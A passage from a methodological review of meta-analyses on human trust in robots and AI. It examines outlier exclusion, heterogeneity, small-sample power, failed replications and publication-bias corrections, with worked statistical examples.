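The table above has 19 studies rather than 21 because McKenna and colleagues removed four outlying effects before comparing the groups, and two studies had no other effects. The average effect fell only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33, but the prediction interval narrowed from (−0.74, 1.45) to (−0.12, 0.78), and I² fell from 70% to 32%. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of the true effects (τ) fell from about 0.53 to 0.21, so removing a ninth of the effects eliminated more than four-fifths of the estimated variance.

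There is a reasonable case for removing extreme results. One of the four was g = 3.03, which came from comparing an algorithm that learned with one that did not, with 24 participants. A difference of three standard deviations is rare in psychology, and a simple error such as mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation can produce one. Leaving such results out also shows whether the average depends on them, and here it hardly does. McKenna and colleagues published both versions and acknowledged that the practice is controversial.

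They dropped an effect if its confidence interval lay entirely above or entirely below that of the pooled estimate. The objection is that they removed results for disagreeing with the average and then reported less disagreement. This rule makes any varied collection look more uniform, even if every result in it is correct. In a random-effects analysis, the variation between settings is one of the things the analyst is trying to measure.

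Two of the four outliers, −0.59 and −0.99, were not extreme by ordinary standards. Both came from a study that compared control of a home-assistance robot by several remote operators with autonomous operation and with control by one operator. They were two of the five effects for large robots. The simple average of all five is −0.27, but without these two it is 0.07, so the exclusion changed the sign of the group's result.

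The wider interval is the better forecast for a new robot, unless a check of the original papers turns up an error. A buyer choosing a design needs to know that some choices lowered trust. The narrower interval would apply only if the buyer knew in advance that the new setting would not be one of the unusual ones.

### Performance and transparency in AI

The largest additions are in research on AI. In a doctoral thesis at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) pooled 592 effect sizes from 120 studies in 104 articles. Yu's search ended in April 2023, before most research on chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yu reports the number of studies for every factor, and it varies greatly.

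Yu corrected the correlations for measurement error, because unreliable questionnaires weaken the observed correlation between the things they measure. The last column below gives a rough prediction interval, calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the true correlations. This column is not in the thesis.

| Factor | Studies | Corrected correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval | Rough range of true correlations |
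|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance | 68 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.73 |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| Whether an AI or a human does the task | 31 | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.39 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Humanlike qualities | 27 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.81 |
| User's age | 22 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 | −0.21 to 0.19 |
| Risk of the task | 18 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 | −0.36 to 0.42 |
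| Social influence | 9 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.77 |
| User's attitude toward technology | 8 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 0.00 to 1.30 |
| User's ability to understand the AI | 3 | 0.51 | −0.14 to 1.16 | 0.02 to 1.00 |

The evidence on performance has improved considerably. In 2011 the correlation came from five papers, and the prediction interval covered practically every possible value. It now comes from 68 studies with almost 25,000 participants, and the average is known to within about 0.06. The correlation in a particular setting is still hard to predict, since it could be anywhere from mildly negative to very strong. I² is above 75% for 19 of the thesis's 30 estimates.

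Much of the variation in the performance results comes from correlational studies. The average correlation was 0.36 in 38 correlational studies and 0.15 in 29 experiments with about 13,000 participants. The experimental average corresponds to d = 0.30, less than half the 0.71 that two 2011 papers reported for robots. The experimental results also vary much less. Their true correlations range from roughly −0.10 to 0.40, compared with roughly −0.27 to 0.99 for the correlational studies.

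These 29 experiments are the best evidence in any of the analyses that better performance causes more trust, and they suggest the effect is modest. However, Yu's definition of performance includes usefulness and ease of use as well as accuracy. Also, although the confidence intervals for the two kinds of study don't overlap, Yu's formal test of the difference was not significant.

Explanations have received even more attention. Atf and Lewis started with 1,305 records and pooled 90 studies on this one factor, finding an average correlation of about 0.20. Their I² was 78%, higher than the 70% for McKenna and colleagues' full set of robot studies, but the true effects vary far less than in the robot studies. They report τ² = 0.009, which gives a prediction interval of about 0.01 to 0.37. I² is a poor guide to how much effects differ because, in large studies, chance contributes so little that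 even small real differences make up most of the observed variation.

By this calculation, explanations nearly always go with slightly higher trust. But some of the 90 studies may not be suitable for it. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies without statistical indicators, yet they count 30 studies that measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and they don't explain how they got correlations from those. They also class 17 of the 90 as studies of data governance and ethics, a topic only loosely related to how an explanation affects people's trust. And they give two different test statistics for what appears to be the same random-effects estimate, 17.1 in a table and 7.68 in the text. The average is probably about right, because it is close to Yu's average for transparency. The narrow prediction interval deserves less confidence, because Yu's transparency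 studies imply about twice as much spread.

### Factors with few or no studies

Half of the thesis's 30 estimates come from fewer than ten studies each. This half includes the five largest correlations, while the two factors with more than 60 studies have correlations of about 0.25. Averages of only a few studies are more likely to be extreme, and several of these factors are opinions reported by the same people who rated their trust. Yu names attitude toward technology and social influence as the strongest factors in their categories, but eight and nine studies are too few to support a firm ranking.

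Yu's estimate for the uncertainty of the task looks wrong. Yu lists four studies with an average correlation of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.00. The studies average fewer than 200 participants, so their correlations should vary by about 0.07 even if the true value is zero. Four independent studies would agree this closely by chance about once in 14,000 times. The zeros more likely come from how someone reported, converted or entered the results, so Yu may in effect have no evidence on this factor.

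Yu identified 34 factors in the literature, but 11 of them have no pooled estimate. These 11 include leadership, organizational culture, regulation and all three job characteristics (experience, authority and autonomy). The thesis is about trust in AI in organizations, and these are the factors most clearly tied to organizations.

Research on what trust leads to is scarcer still. The only consequence with enough data was task performance, and that data consisted of four effects from two articles. The correlation was −0.38, so people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. In both articles, participants with more trust were more likely to go along with an AI that was wrong. We can't infer from this result whether people who trust the AI more also do worse when it is usually right.

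Other analysts found similar gaps. Kaplan and colleagues had 65 articles to cover chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms, an average of about 16 for each type of AI before any division by factor. They reported that every broad category they examined predicted trust, but they also identified areas with no empirical research. A 2026 review, *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, found that surveys dominate research in that field and that experiments remain scarce. More surveys will add studies but little evidence about what causes trust.

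A meta-analysis can also be large overall but have little evidence on individual factors. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants. Its outcome was acceptance of an AI in place of a human, which overlaps with trust but is not the same. On average, people slightly preferred the human (d = −0.15), but the effects varied widely (I² = 93%). The middle half ranged from −0.43 to 0.26, so a preference for the AI was also common.

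Far fewer effects involved any one feature of the AI. Of the 287 effects, 21 involved an AI that people saw as more capable than a human, 18 involved a humanlike AI, eight involved a cost to the user, and seven involved an AI whose workings users could see. Li and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept an AI that cost money (p = 0.044). This result did not hold in other versions of their statistical model, and they traced the instability to a few observations. They acknowledged the problem but kept the finding in their main results.

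These results also come from comparing studies whose AI had a feature with studies whose AI did not, so other differences between the studies could explain them. For capability, the second group also includes studies that didn't specify it.

### How much of the published research reaches a meta-analysis

Many more studies have been published than the meta-analyses pooled. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, counted 1,156 empirical articles that measured trust in AI. The 65 articles that Kaplan and colleagues pooled equal about 6% of that number, and Yu's 104 equal 9%. Research on automation shows a similar gap. Hoff and Bashir found 127 eligible studies for a review that did not pool results, while Schaefer and colleagues could use 30 for their experimental estimates.

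These percentages exaggerate the loss, because the searches covered different years and used different rules. An article can also measure trust without testing any factor that might influence it, which leaves nothing to pool. A better measure is the number of articles that passed the topic screening but were then excluded because they lacked the necessary statistics. Yu excluded 67 articles for this reason, and 104 remained. McKenna and colleagues excluded 64 of their 85 candidates, mostly for the same reason.

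Some of this evidence could be recovered without new experiments, if the original researchers still have their data. If Yu had been able to use the 67 missing articles, the collection would have grown by nearly two-thirds. But most of the added evidence would probably cover factors that already have many studies, since researchers keep choosing the same few. Better reporting also would not fix the field's heavy reliance on exploratory methods or its lack of theoretical models tied to particular contexts, both of which Benk and colleagues found.

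### Shared studies and shared authors

Hancock is an author of the 2011, 2016, 2021 and 2023 analyses that supply the best-known figures on robots, automation and AI. Several of his coauthors recur too. Kaplan, Billings and Schaefer also worked on *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust in general. The consistency of a stable team makes its results easier to compare over time. But the same people also decided what counts as a human, machine or environmental factor, so a questionable coding rule in one analysis can carry over to the next.

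*Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 update, also builds on the team's earlier robot analysis, so it probably reuses much of the same data. Its reference list includes the 2010 paper on a robotic health assistant that supplied one of the five performance correlations in 2011, and at least five other robot studies from 2007 to 2010, although not every cited study was necessarily pooled. According to the abstract, the new analysis "validates the overarching categories" of the old one, but "validates" is too strong a word for agreement between two analyses that share authors, categories and probably studies.

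A simple calculation shows how much reuse can matter. Suppose that one average is based on n₁ equally precise studies and another on n₂, with m studies in common. The correlation between their sampling errors is

m / √(n₁ × n₂)

If a 45-study update contained all 11 of the earlier experiments, the correlation between the two pooled estimates would be 11/√(11 × 45) = 0.49. If the first analysis overestimated the effect by chance, the second would then tend to overestimate it too, and readers could mistake the agreement for a replication.

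Reuse is not a mistake in itself. Anyone who wants the best single estimate should include all the sound evidence, old and new. The error lies in counting the update as a second, independent result. To see what the new studies add, an analyst can subtract the old ones. If the average fell from 0.71 with 11 studies to 0.60 with 45, the 34 new studies must have averaged

(45 × 0.60 − 11 × 0.71) / 34 = 0.56

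These figures are invented, but any team that updates an earlier analysis could easily report the real ones.

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) covers a population that the adult analyses largely leave out. The meta-analyses by Yu, by Atf and Lewis, and by McKenna and colleagues share no authors with Hancock's group, but separate teams can still use the same experiments. Four of the 21 studies in McKenna and colleagues' analysis, supplying eight of its 36 effects, appear in the reference list of the 2021 update. Tracy Sanders, the first author of one of the four, also coauthored the Army report on automation. Atf and Lewis searched two of the same databases as Yu for many of the same years, so their similar averages for explanations and transparency probably come partly from the same papers.

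McKenna and colleagues and the 2011 analysis provide the clearest case of independent evidence, because the publication dates rule out shared studies. Both found that the factors experimenters vary in robot studies change trust by a small to medium amount on average. However, the newer studies did not reproduce the earlier ranking that put performance first.

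## Small samples and failed replications

Two sets of robot studies can disagree about which factor matters most simply because each study had few participants. A small experiment often misses a real effect and usually overestimates the effects it does find. Pooling results can reveal effects that individual studies missed, but it does not always correct the overestimates.

### Why small studies exaggerate

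Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study "detects" an effect when it gets a statistically significant result, which by convention is one that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Power rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect.

Suppose that a robot's apology after a mistake really does raise trust by d = 0.4. A researcher compares 15 people who hear the apology with 15 who don't. The standard error of the difference is

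√(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.37

With 30 people, an estimate has to lie at least 2.05 standard errors from zero to be significant, so the researcher needs a d of at least 0.75. The true effect is only 0.4, so she will reach 0.75 only if chance adds a lot to her estimate. That happens about 19% of the time (a power of 0.19). About one time in seven, her estimate will have the wrong sign, as if apologies lowered trust.

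Any significant positive result she gets will be at least 0.75, nearly double the true effect. Significant results from such experiments would average about 0.97. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It can happen without dishonesty or error, because it comes from looking only at estimates that pass a threshold well above the true value. The table shows how the exaggeration shrinks as the groups grow, with the true effect fixed at 0.4.

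| People per group | Power | Smallest significant d | Average significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

An effect of 0.4 is a fair assumption for this field. McKenna and colleagues reported an average of 0.36 for robots, and Yu's experiments on AI performance imply about 0.30. Leichtmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.21 across a century of social psychology, which converts to d = 0.43.

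Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. Suppose researchers test 200 possible influences on trust, of which 100 have a true effect of 0.4 and 100 have none. With 15 people per group, they will detect about 19 of the real effects and get about five false alarms, so about a fifth of their positive findings will be wrong. With 100 people per group, they will detect about 80 real effects and still get about five false alarms, so only about 6% of their positive findings will be wrong. If only 40 of the 200 influences are real, about half of the positive findings from the small studies will be wrong.

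### How small the samples are

To judge how well human-robot experiments would replicate, Leichtmann and colleagues searched two years of publications for meta-analyses of such studies. They found eight, added a ninth that was about to be published, and report median sample sizes for four of the nine. The last two columns below, which are not from their article, show how a study of the median size would perform if it compared two groups of equal size and the true effect were 0.4.

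| Subject | Median sample | Power | Smallest significant d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's trust in robots | 29 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Personal space around robots | 37 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Robots at work | 22 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| The uncanny valley (unease at almost-human robots) | 21 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

In a fifth meta-analysis, on robots that help with cognitive training, about three-quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. Leichtmann and colleagues concluded that many experiments in the field probably have too little statistical power and report exaggerated effects. They call this estimate preliminary because they inferred it indirectly from meta-analyses that cover only some areas of the field.

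Only the first row of the table is about trust. One of the nine meta-analyses covers adults' trust in robots, but Leichtmann and colleagues give no sample sizes for it. The 2011 data can serve as a rough substitute. A typical effect from those robot experiments had a sampling variance of 0.07, which corresponds to about 57 people split between two groups and a power of 0.32. That power is higher than in any row of the table, but studies with it would still miss about two out of three real effects.

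A large total sample can also make a study look stronger than it is. Ross's fourth experiment had 330 participants, a large number for this field, but they were split among at least nine conditions. With at most 37 people in each, a comparison between two conditions has a margin of error of about ±0.46.

The problem of small samples is worst in studies of children. Stower and colleagues estimated that more humanlike robots raise children's social trust, meaning their willingness to confide in a robot or believe its promises, by d = 0.18. They calculated that the typical study had an 11% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For between-subjects studies, they based this on an average sample of 34, but the figure is right only if each group had 34 children. If 34 was the whole sample, the chance was about 8%.

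The calculation uses an imprecise estimate of the effect size, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38. Even if the true effect were 0.38, studies with groups of 34 would detect it only a third of the time. So when one of these studies finds no difference between two robots, that is weak evidence that children trust them equally.

Research on AI uses much larger samples. Yu's 29 experiments on AI performance had about 13,000 participants, an average of roughly 450 each. An experiment with two groups of 225 has an 89% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. A few very large experiments may have raised the average, but small samples are mainly a problem in research with physical robots.

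Samples in robot research are often small partly because a laboratory with one robot has to run its participants one at a time, while an online experimenter can show a thousand people a video of a robot in an afternoon. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of whether eerie robots and avatars lose people's trust. In 42 of them, participants only saw or heard recordings, images or transcripts. The samples were correspondingly larger than in most robot research. Of the 53 studies, 14 had fewer than 50 people, eight had 50 to 99, and 31 had at least 100. A few of the smallest may be interview studies, which should not be judged by statistical power.

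Leichtmann and colleagues worry that if journals insist on large samples, researchers may give up real encounters with robots for cheap online studies, as happened in social psychology. Laboratories still run small experiments with real machines. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), 54 people solved tangram puzzles with a robot that made three mistakes per session. The researchers call this sample "relatively moderate" and ask for larger ones. A comparison of two groups of 27 would have a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4.

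### Planning a sample around a large effect

Before collecting data, researchers can run a power analysis to calculate how many participants they need for a chosen power and an assumed effect size. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues wrote *Have I Got the Power?*, a guide to the method, because most papers at recent human-robot interaction conferences did not report a power analysis.

A power analysis is only as good as the assumed effect. For two groups and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

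n = 16 / d²

For 80% power, a study comparing two groups needs about 25 participants per group if the standardized effect is 0.8, 64 if it is 0.5, 100 if it is 0.4, and 400 if it is 0.2. Halving the assumed effect quadruples the required sample. A researcher who can recruit only 50 participants can justify that sample by assuming an effect of 0.8. If the true effect is 0.4, her power will be 28%, though she will report 80%.

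In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked participants to recognize pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The team calculated that they needed 51 people to detect a large effect with 80% power, and they recruited 75. With the settings that reproduce their figure of 51, a medium effect would have required about 120 people and a small one about 730.

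In this case the consequences were mild, because the team's main question didn't depend on comparing the groups. They wanted to know whether the aid's failures lowered trust more than its successes raised it, so they asked for a trust rating after each of 40 trials, which gave them 39 changes in trust per person. They found that failures had the larger effect. Because each participant supplied both kinds of change, 75 people provided a lot of evidence on this question. They would provide much weaker evidence on whether people trust a 90% aid more than an 80% one, since only about 25 people used each.

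Basing the assumed effect on earlier research doesn't necessarily help, because the published effects may be exaggerated. If a researcher reads that apologies raise trust by 0.97, the average significant result from groups of 15, she will calculate that she needs 17 people per group. Her power will then be about 0.2. If she finds no significant effect, she may conclude that apologies don't work, and if she does find one, her estimate will again be far too large.

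Small studies can still be worth running. In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, Fischer (2020) responded to a primer on experiments with robots by arguing that it was useful but that nobody should take it as a guide to human-robot interaction research in general. Leichtmann and colleagues also want more exploratory and qualitative work, and suggest that a field without solid theories may not be ready to test hypotheses. Watching a dozen people closely can show a designer why they distrust a robot, but not how much less they trust it than another robot, which is what a meta-analyst needs from a study.

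### Testing the same people more than once

A small sample is less of a problem in a within-subjects design, where every participant tries every version of the system. Some people give high trust ratings to almost anything and others give low ones. Those differences add noise to a comparison between two groups, but they largely cancel out when the same people rate every version.

How much this saves depends on the correlation ρ between a person's two ratings. To reach the same power, a within-subjects study with two conditions needs only a fraction

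(1 − ρ) / 2

of the participants. With a correlation of 0.5, that is a quarter. Stower and colleagues give the sample needed to detect their effect of 0.18 as 491 children per condition for separate groups and 247 per condition for a within-subjects study. This looks like a saving of half, but the same 247 children would be in both conditions. The real comparison is 982 children against 247.

A sample of 32 can therefore be reasonable. In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), each participant rated several robots' faces. The researchers calculated that they needed 23 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect, and they recruited 32. If each person had rated only one face, comparing just two faces would have taken about 210 people. The table of medians above assumes separate groups, so it underestimates the power of studies like this one.

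The drawback of this saving is that one condition can affect the next. In the same study, participants also played a game in which they chose how many tokens to give each robot. The researchers never showed them how the robots responded, because a robot that kept the tokens might have made people stingier with the next one. This prevented the problem, but participants never learned whether their trust was justified.

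A within-subjects design cannot help with most human factors, such as age, because the same participant cannot be tested as both a young person and an old one. Comparing different kinds of people requires many participants of each kind. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which tested a robot on construction-style tasks, describes its sample as large enough to detect medium effects within the same people, but calls for a larger one to find out whether craft workers and managers respond differently.

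A within-subjects study can also be too small. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a humanoid robot deliberately broke people's trust and then tried to repair it. Twenty-four people took part, but the researchers discarded the data from ten of them because the robot had technical problems. Among the other 14, moral trust, which concerns a robot's honesty and ethics, fell significantly after the violation (p = 0.003). Trust in the robot's performance did not change significantly (p = 0.07).

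The results don't show that the violation damaged moral trust but spared performance trust. If the researchers used ordinary paired t-tests, performance trust (p = 0.07) changed by about half a standard deviation, a medium effect, and moral trust changed by about one standard deviation. With only 14 participants, both results are compatible with the same true effect.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

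The calculations so far show that small studies should often mislead. To find out whether a particular study did, researchers have to repeat it with more people. A direct replication copies the original as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different robot or task, so if it fails, that change could be the reason.

The most informative example on trust in robots comes from Ullman, Aladia and Malle (2021). According to Leichtmann and colleagues, the team came to doubt one of its own results because the original experiment had only 42 participants and low power. The team used power analyses to plan three larger studies: a conceptual replication with a different robot and 140 people, a direct replication with the original robot and 200 people, and an online comparison with 396 people. All three failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team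 concluded that its main finding must have been a false positive.

The original result was most likely a false positive. The main alternative is that the first study greatly exaggerated a small real effect. Suppose that each study compared two equal groups. With 42 people, the original study could have found a significant result only if its estimate of d was at least 0.62. If the true effect were that large, the direct replication would have had a 99% chance of detecting it, so the original estimate was almost certainly too high. A smaller effect is harder to exclude, because the direct replication would have missed a true d of 0.3 44% of the time. All three studies would have missed it only about 4% of the time, but this assumes that the two that changed the robot or the setting tested the same effect.

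Leichtmann and Nitsch attempted a conceptual replication of earlier research that had found a social desirability effect in people's answers to a computer, meaning a tendency to give answers that please or make a good impression. They replaced the computer with a humanoid robot, which should have provided stronger social cues, and based their sample of 107 on a power analysis, but found no significant effect. Participants in trust studies often rate a robot soon after meeting it, and politeness could inflate their ratings, so the null result is mildly reassuring. But if the study compared two groups, it had 80% power only for effects of about 0.54 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest politeness effect.

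A failed replication does not always count against the original study. Leichtmann and colleagues also describe a team that repeated a robot experiment in virtual reality and did not get the original results. The replication had only 38 participants, and a simulated robot may affect people differently from a real one, so the failure is hard to interpret.

Some replications have succeeded. Bejarano and Williams (2024) repeated an earlier study by Williams and others about trust in groups of robots, where people may be unsure whether they are trusting one robot, the whole group or something else. The researchers suspected that the robots' apparent gender had affected the original findings, so they controlled for it in an online study with 189 people. They found the same key results. Williams worked on both studies, so a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

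In another project, teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico tested a robot version of the joint Simon effect, a reaction-time effect that appears when two partners share a simple task. The teams had 47, 51 and 72 participants, and the effect replicated. They also planned to test how people perceived the robot, but two of the teams lost the data they needed for this.

These few cases can't show what proportion of trust findings would replicate. In psychology, a large project repeated 100 experiments and reproduced 39 of the effects. Nobody has done anything similar for robots, and *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), a workshop at the IEEE RO-MAN conference, described the size of the problem as "yet unknown". A follow-up workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*,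 set out plans for a "Many Robots" project in which many laboratories would repeat the same study. The planners still had to choose the studies and the robots, and find ways to persuade the original researchers to cooperate. The robots are a particular obstacle because many are expensive, some are one-off prototypes, and the code that ran them may no longer work.

### When pooling makes up for small samples

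Researchers who work with small samples can reasonably reply that meta-analysis exists to solve this problem. Suppose ten experiments have 30 people each, and the true effect is 0.4 in all of them. Only about two of the ten will be significant, and someone who simply counts results will conclude that the effect probably doesn't exist. The pooled estimate, based on all 300 people, has a standard error of 0.12 and a 93% chance of being significant.

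Counting results is still common. Alipour and colleagues counted how many studies reported that eeriness affects trust instead of calculating a pooled effect, and put ten in the "no effect" category. In one of these, from 2022, 119 people judged either a cartoonish or a hyper-realistic avatar, and the two types got similar trustworthiness ratings. A study that split 119 people into two equal groups would miss a true effect of 0.4 about 42% of the time. The "no effect" category may therefore include several studies that were too small to detect an effect. A meta-analyst could use their numbers without sorting them into successes and failures.

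Stower and colleagues made this argument for their own meta-analysis. Studies of children had found few differences between physical and virtual robots, and the team wanted to know whether this was because there were none or because the samples were too small to show them. The results for social trust varied little more than they would by chance, which is close to ideal for pooling. The pooled estimate of 0.18 has a standard error of 0.10, which makes it about as precise as one experiment with 390 children. It is much more precise than any of the original studies, but it still doesn't settle the question, because the confidence interval includes both no effect and an effect close to medium size.

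Pooling works this well only if the analyst gets all the results or a fair selection of them. Suppose researchers publish the apology experiment only when it gives a significant positive result. They would need to run about 54 experiments with 30 people each to publish ten. A meta-analysis of those ten would give an average of about 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.20, which excludes the true effect of 0.4. Adding more experiments selected in the same way would narrow the interval around the wrong value. With larger experiments, this selection would barely bias the average. If each group had 200 people, 98% of the experiments would be significant, and their average would be 0.41.

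Large replications can also correct a pooled estimate that a small study has distorted, if the meta-analysis includes them. A fixed-effect average of the original 42-person trust experiment and its three successors would give the original 5% of the weight, and a random-effects model would give it somewhat more. Without the successors, the original could easily be one of only two or three studies of its factor in the analysis.

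If true effects vary between settings, many small studies can estimate the average effect better than one large study. In the three invented studies of the screening aid, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.38. With that much variation, one experiment with 300 people would measure the effect in its own setting precisely, but that setting might be unusual, so its estimate of the average across all settings would have a standard error of 0.40. Ten experiments with 30 people each, in ten different settings, would together have a standard error of 0.17. This is the best argument for the way robot researchers work, with many laboratories each testing a few dozen people on a different machine. However, it depends on the laboratories testing the same factor, which they rarely do.

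## Publication bias and unreported results

Replication and pooling help less when some results never reach the analyst. Researchers may leave a study unpublished, publish it without an outcome they measured, or mention the outcome without the figures needed to calculate an effect size. All three can inflate a pooled estimate, but they call for different remedies, and most statistical tests for this bias address only unpublished studies.

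### Studies that never appear

Suppose that a friendlier voice raises trust in a robot by d = 0.2, and that researchers run 1,000 experiments on this with 20 people per group. An estimate must reach 0.64 to be significant, so only about 90 experiments give a significant positive result. After the small-sample correction, those 90 average 0.79 and the other 910 average 0.14. If all of the 90 appear in print but only one in five of the rest, the published average is

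(90 × 0.79 + 182 × 0.14) / 272 = 0.36

Inverse-variance weighting lowers this to about 0.34, because the variance formula gives large estimates slightly less weight. The meta-analyst would report an effect about 70% too large. She might not suspect anything, since two-thirds of the published experiments would be non-significant. Null results in a literature are therefore weak evidence that no results are missing.

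The size of this bias depends on the sample size and the true effect. With 200 people per group, about half of the experiments would be significant, and the same filter would give a published average of 0.25. If a friendlier voice had no effect, experiments with 20 people per group would have a published average of only 0.07. A filter of this strength can therefore make a small effect look closer to medium, but it can't make a nonexistent effect look medium.

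### Outcomes that a paper leaves out

A researcher can measure trust in several ways in one experiment, for example with a questionnaire, by counting how often people follow the robot's advice, and by letting them invest money with it. If she reports only the measure with the largest effect, she exaggerates the effect even though she publishes every study. For three equally precise measures that correlate at ρ, the average exaggeration is about

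0.85 × √(1 − ρ) × SE

With 20 people per group and a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is 0.19, so a true effect of 0.20 would appear as 0.39. With 200 people per group, the inflation would be only 0.06.

A search for unpublished studies would not reveal results that were left out of a published study. To detect them, the analyst would need to know what the researcher had planned to measure.

### Results without figures

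In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, Xu, Chen and You (2023) pooled experiments on how a robot's social cues, such as its voice, face and movements, affect trust. For nine of the 44 effects, the original paper gave no figure and said only that the result was non-significant. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated each average twice, first counting the missing effects as zero and then leaving them out.

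| Cue | Effects | Effects without figures | Correlation, missing counted as zero | Correlation, missing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Voice | 8 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Language | 7 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Movement | 8 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Face | 6 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| All, including other cues | 44 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The choice changes the ranking, with language having the strongest effect in one version and movement in the other. A designer who read only the second version might spend money on smoother gestures because it omits four disappointing results.

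The nine effects come from three papers, and five come from a single paper by Terzioğlu and others on a robot arm. That paper also measured social presence, the feeling of being with another social being. Xu and colleagues could calculate three of its five effects on social presence, all large, but none of its five effects on trust. An analyst who left out results without figures would keep only the paper's successes.

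The missing figures account for about two-thirds of the published overall gap, which is from 0.138 to 0.173 before rounding. The forest plots, which chart every effect, show that the two versions also differ by one study, for reasons unrelated to missing figures. The lower average includes a study by Toader and others with a correlation of about 0.08, while the higher one instead includes a study by Torre and others with a correlation of about 0.39. Using the Torre study in both versions gives averages of 0.149 and 0.173.

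A non-significant effect can also be negative, so zero is not the lowest possible value. The average would be about 0.12 if all nine effects had fallen just short of significance in the negative direction, and about 0.18 if they had done so in the positive direction. The missing figures can't change the overall conclusion that social cues have a small effect on trust.

Most teams leave out studies that don't report the statistics they need. McKenna and colleagues lost most of their candidate articles this way and also omitted results from non-parametric tests, which researchers often use with small samples. Atf and Lewis excluded studies that did not report the main statistics. If authors omit figures mainly when a result is disappointing, these averages are too high. If they omit them for unrelated reasons, such as a conference's page limit, the averages are less precise but not biased.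 Neither article gives enough detail about the excluded studies to tell which happened.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

Most checks for unpublished studies rely on the fact that favoring significant results for publication distorts the published findings of small studies more than those of large ones. A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, and the most precise studies at the top. Chance scatters small studies more widely than large ones, so a complete set should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the funnel has a gap on one side near the bottom.

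Egger's regression tests for funnel plot asymmetry statistically instead of by eye. The analyst regresses the effect sizes on their standard errors, giving precise studies more weight. A slope clearly different from zero indicates asymmetry. The line's value at a standard error of zero serves as a corrected estimate, because it is the predicted result of an infinitely large study.

In the invented experiments on the robot's voice, the published effects averaged 0.34 in small studies, each with a standard error of 0.32, and 0.25 in large studies, each with a standard error of 0.10. A line through those two points has a slope of 0.42 and gives an estimated effect of 0.21 at a standard error of zero, close to the true effect of 0.2. The method works here because the collection includes large studies and the true effect is the same in every study.

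Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, applied this test to ratings of how humanlike and likable people found robots. For human-likeness, the slope was clearly positive, and the correction lowered the average rating from 2.36 to 2.10. They concluded that some studies with low ratings might be missing.

The correction may instead come from a misread chart. Their data include two samples of 41 people, both from one study and read from a chart, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02. A standard error of 0.01 would mean that people's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.06 on a five-point scale, which is hardly believable. With ordinary inverse-variance weights, that sample would count as much as 225 samples with a more typical standard error of 0.15. The two samples have average ratings of 2.04 and 2.11, close to the corrected value.

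The funnel plot for likability ratings was slightly lopsided, but Mara and colleagues pointed out that many scores were close to the top of the scale. Ratings can't rise above the maximum, so the plot would be uneven even if no study were missing.

### Trim-and-fill, fail-safe N and selection models

Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the symmetry of the funnel plot. The analyst estimates how many extreme studies on one side lack a counterpart on the other, removes them and recalculates the center, repeating these steps until the number of removed studies stops changing. She then puts those studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the opposite side, and calculates a new average.

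Trim-and-fill assumes that the most extreme results on one side are missing, but a significance filter removes nonsignificant results, whether or not they are extreme. In the invented literature, the unpublished experiments had an average effect of 0.14, and most of their results were not extreme. Trim-and-fill can therefore correct too little. If effects vary for reasons other than publication bias, it can also add studies that nobody ran.

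Fail-safe N is the number of unpublished studies with an average effect of zero that would make the pooled result non-significant. If Z is each study's test statistic, the formula is

N = (ΣZ)² / 2.71 − k

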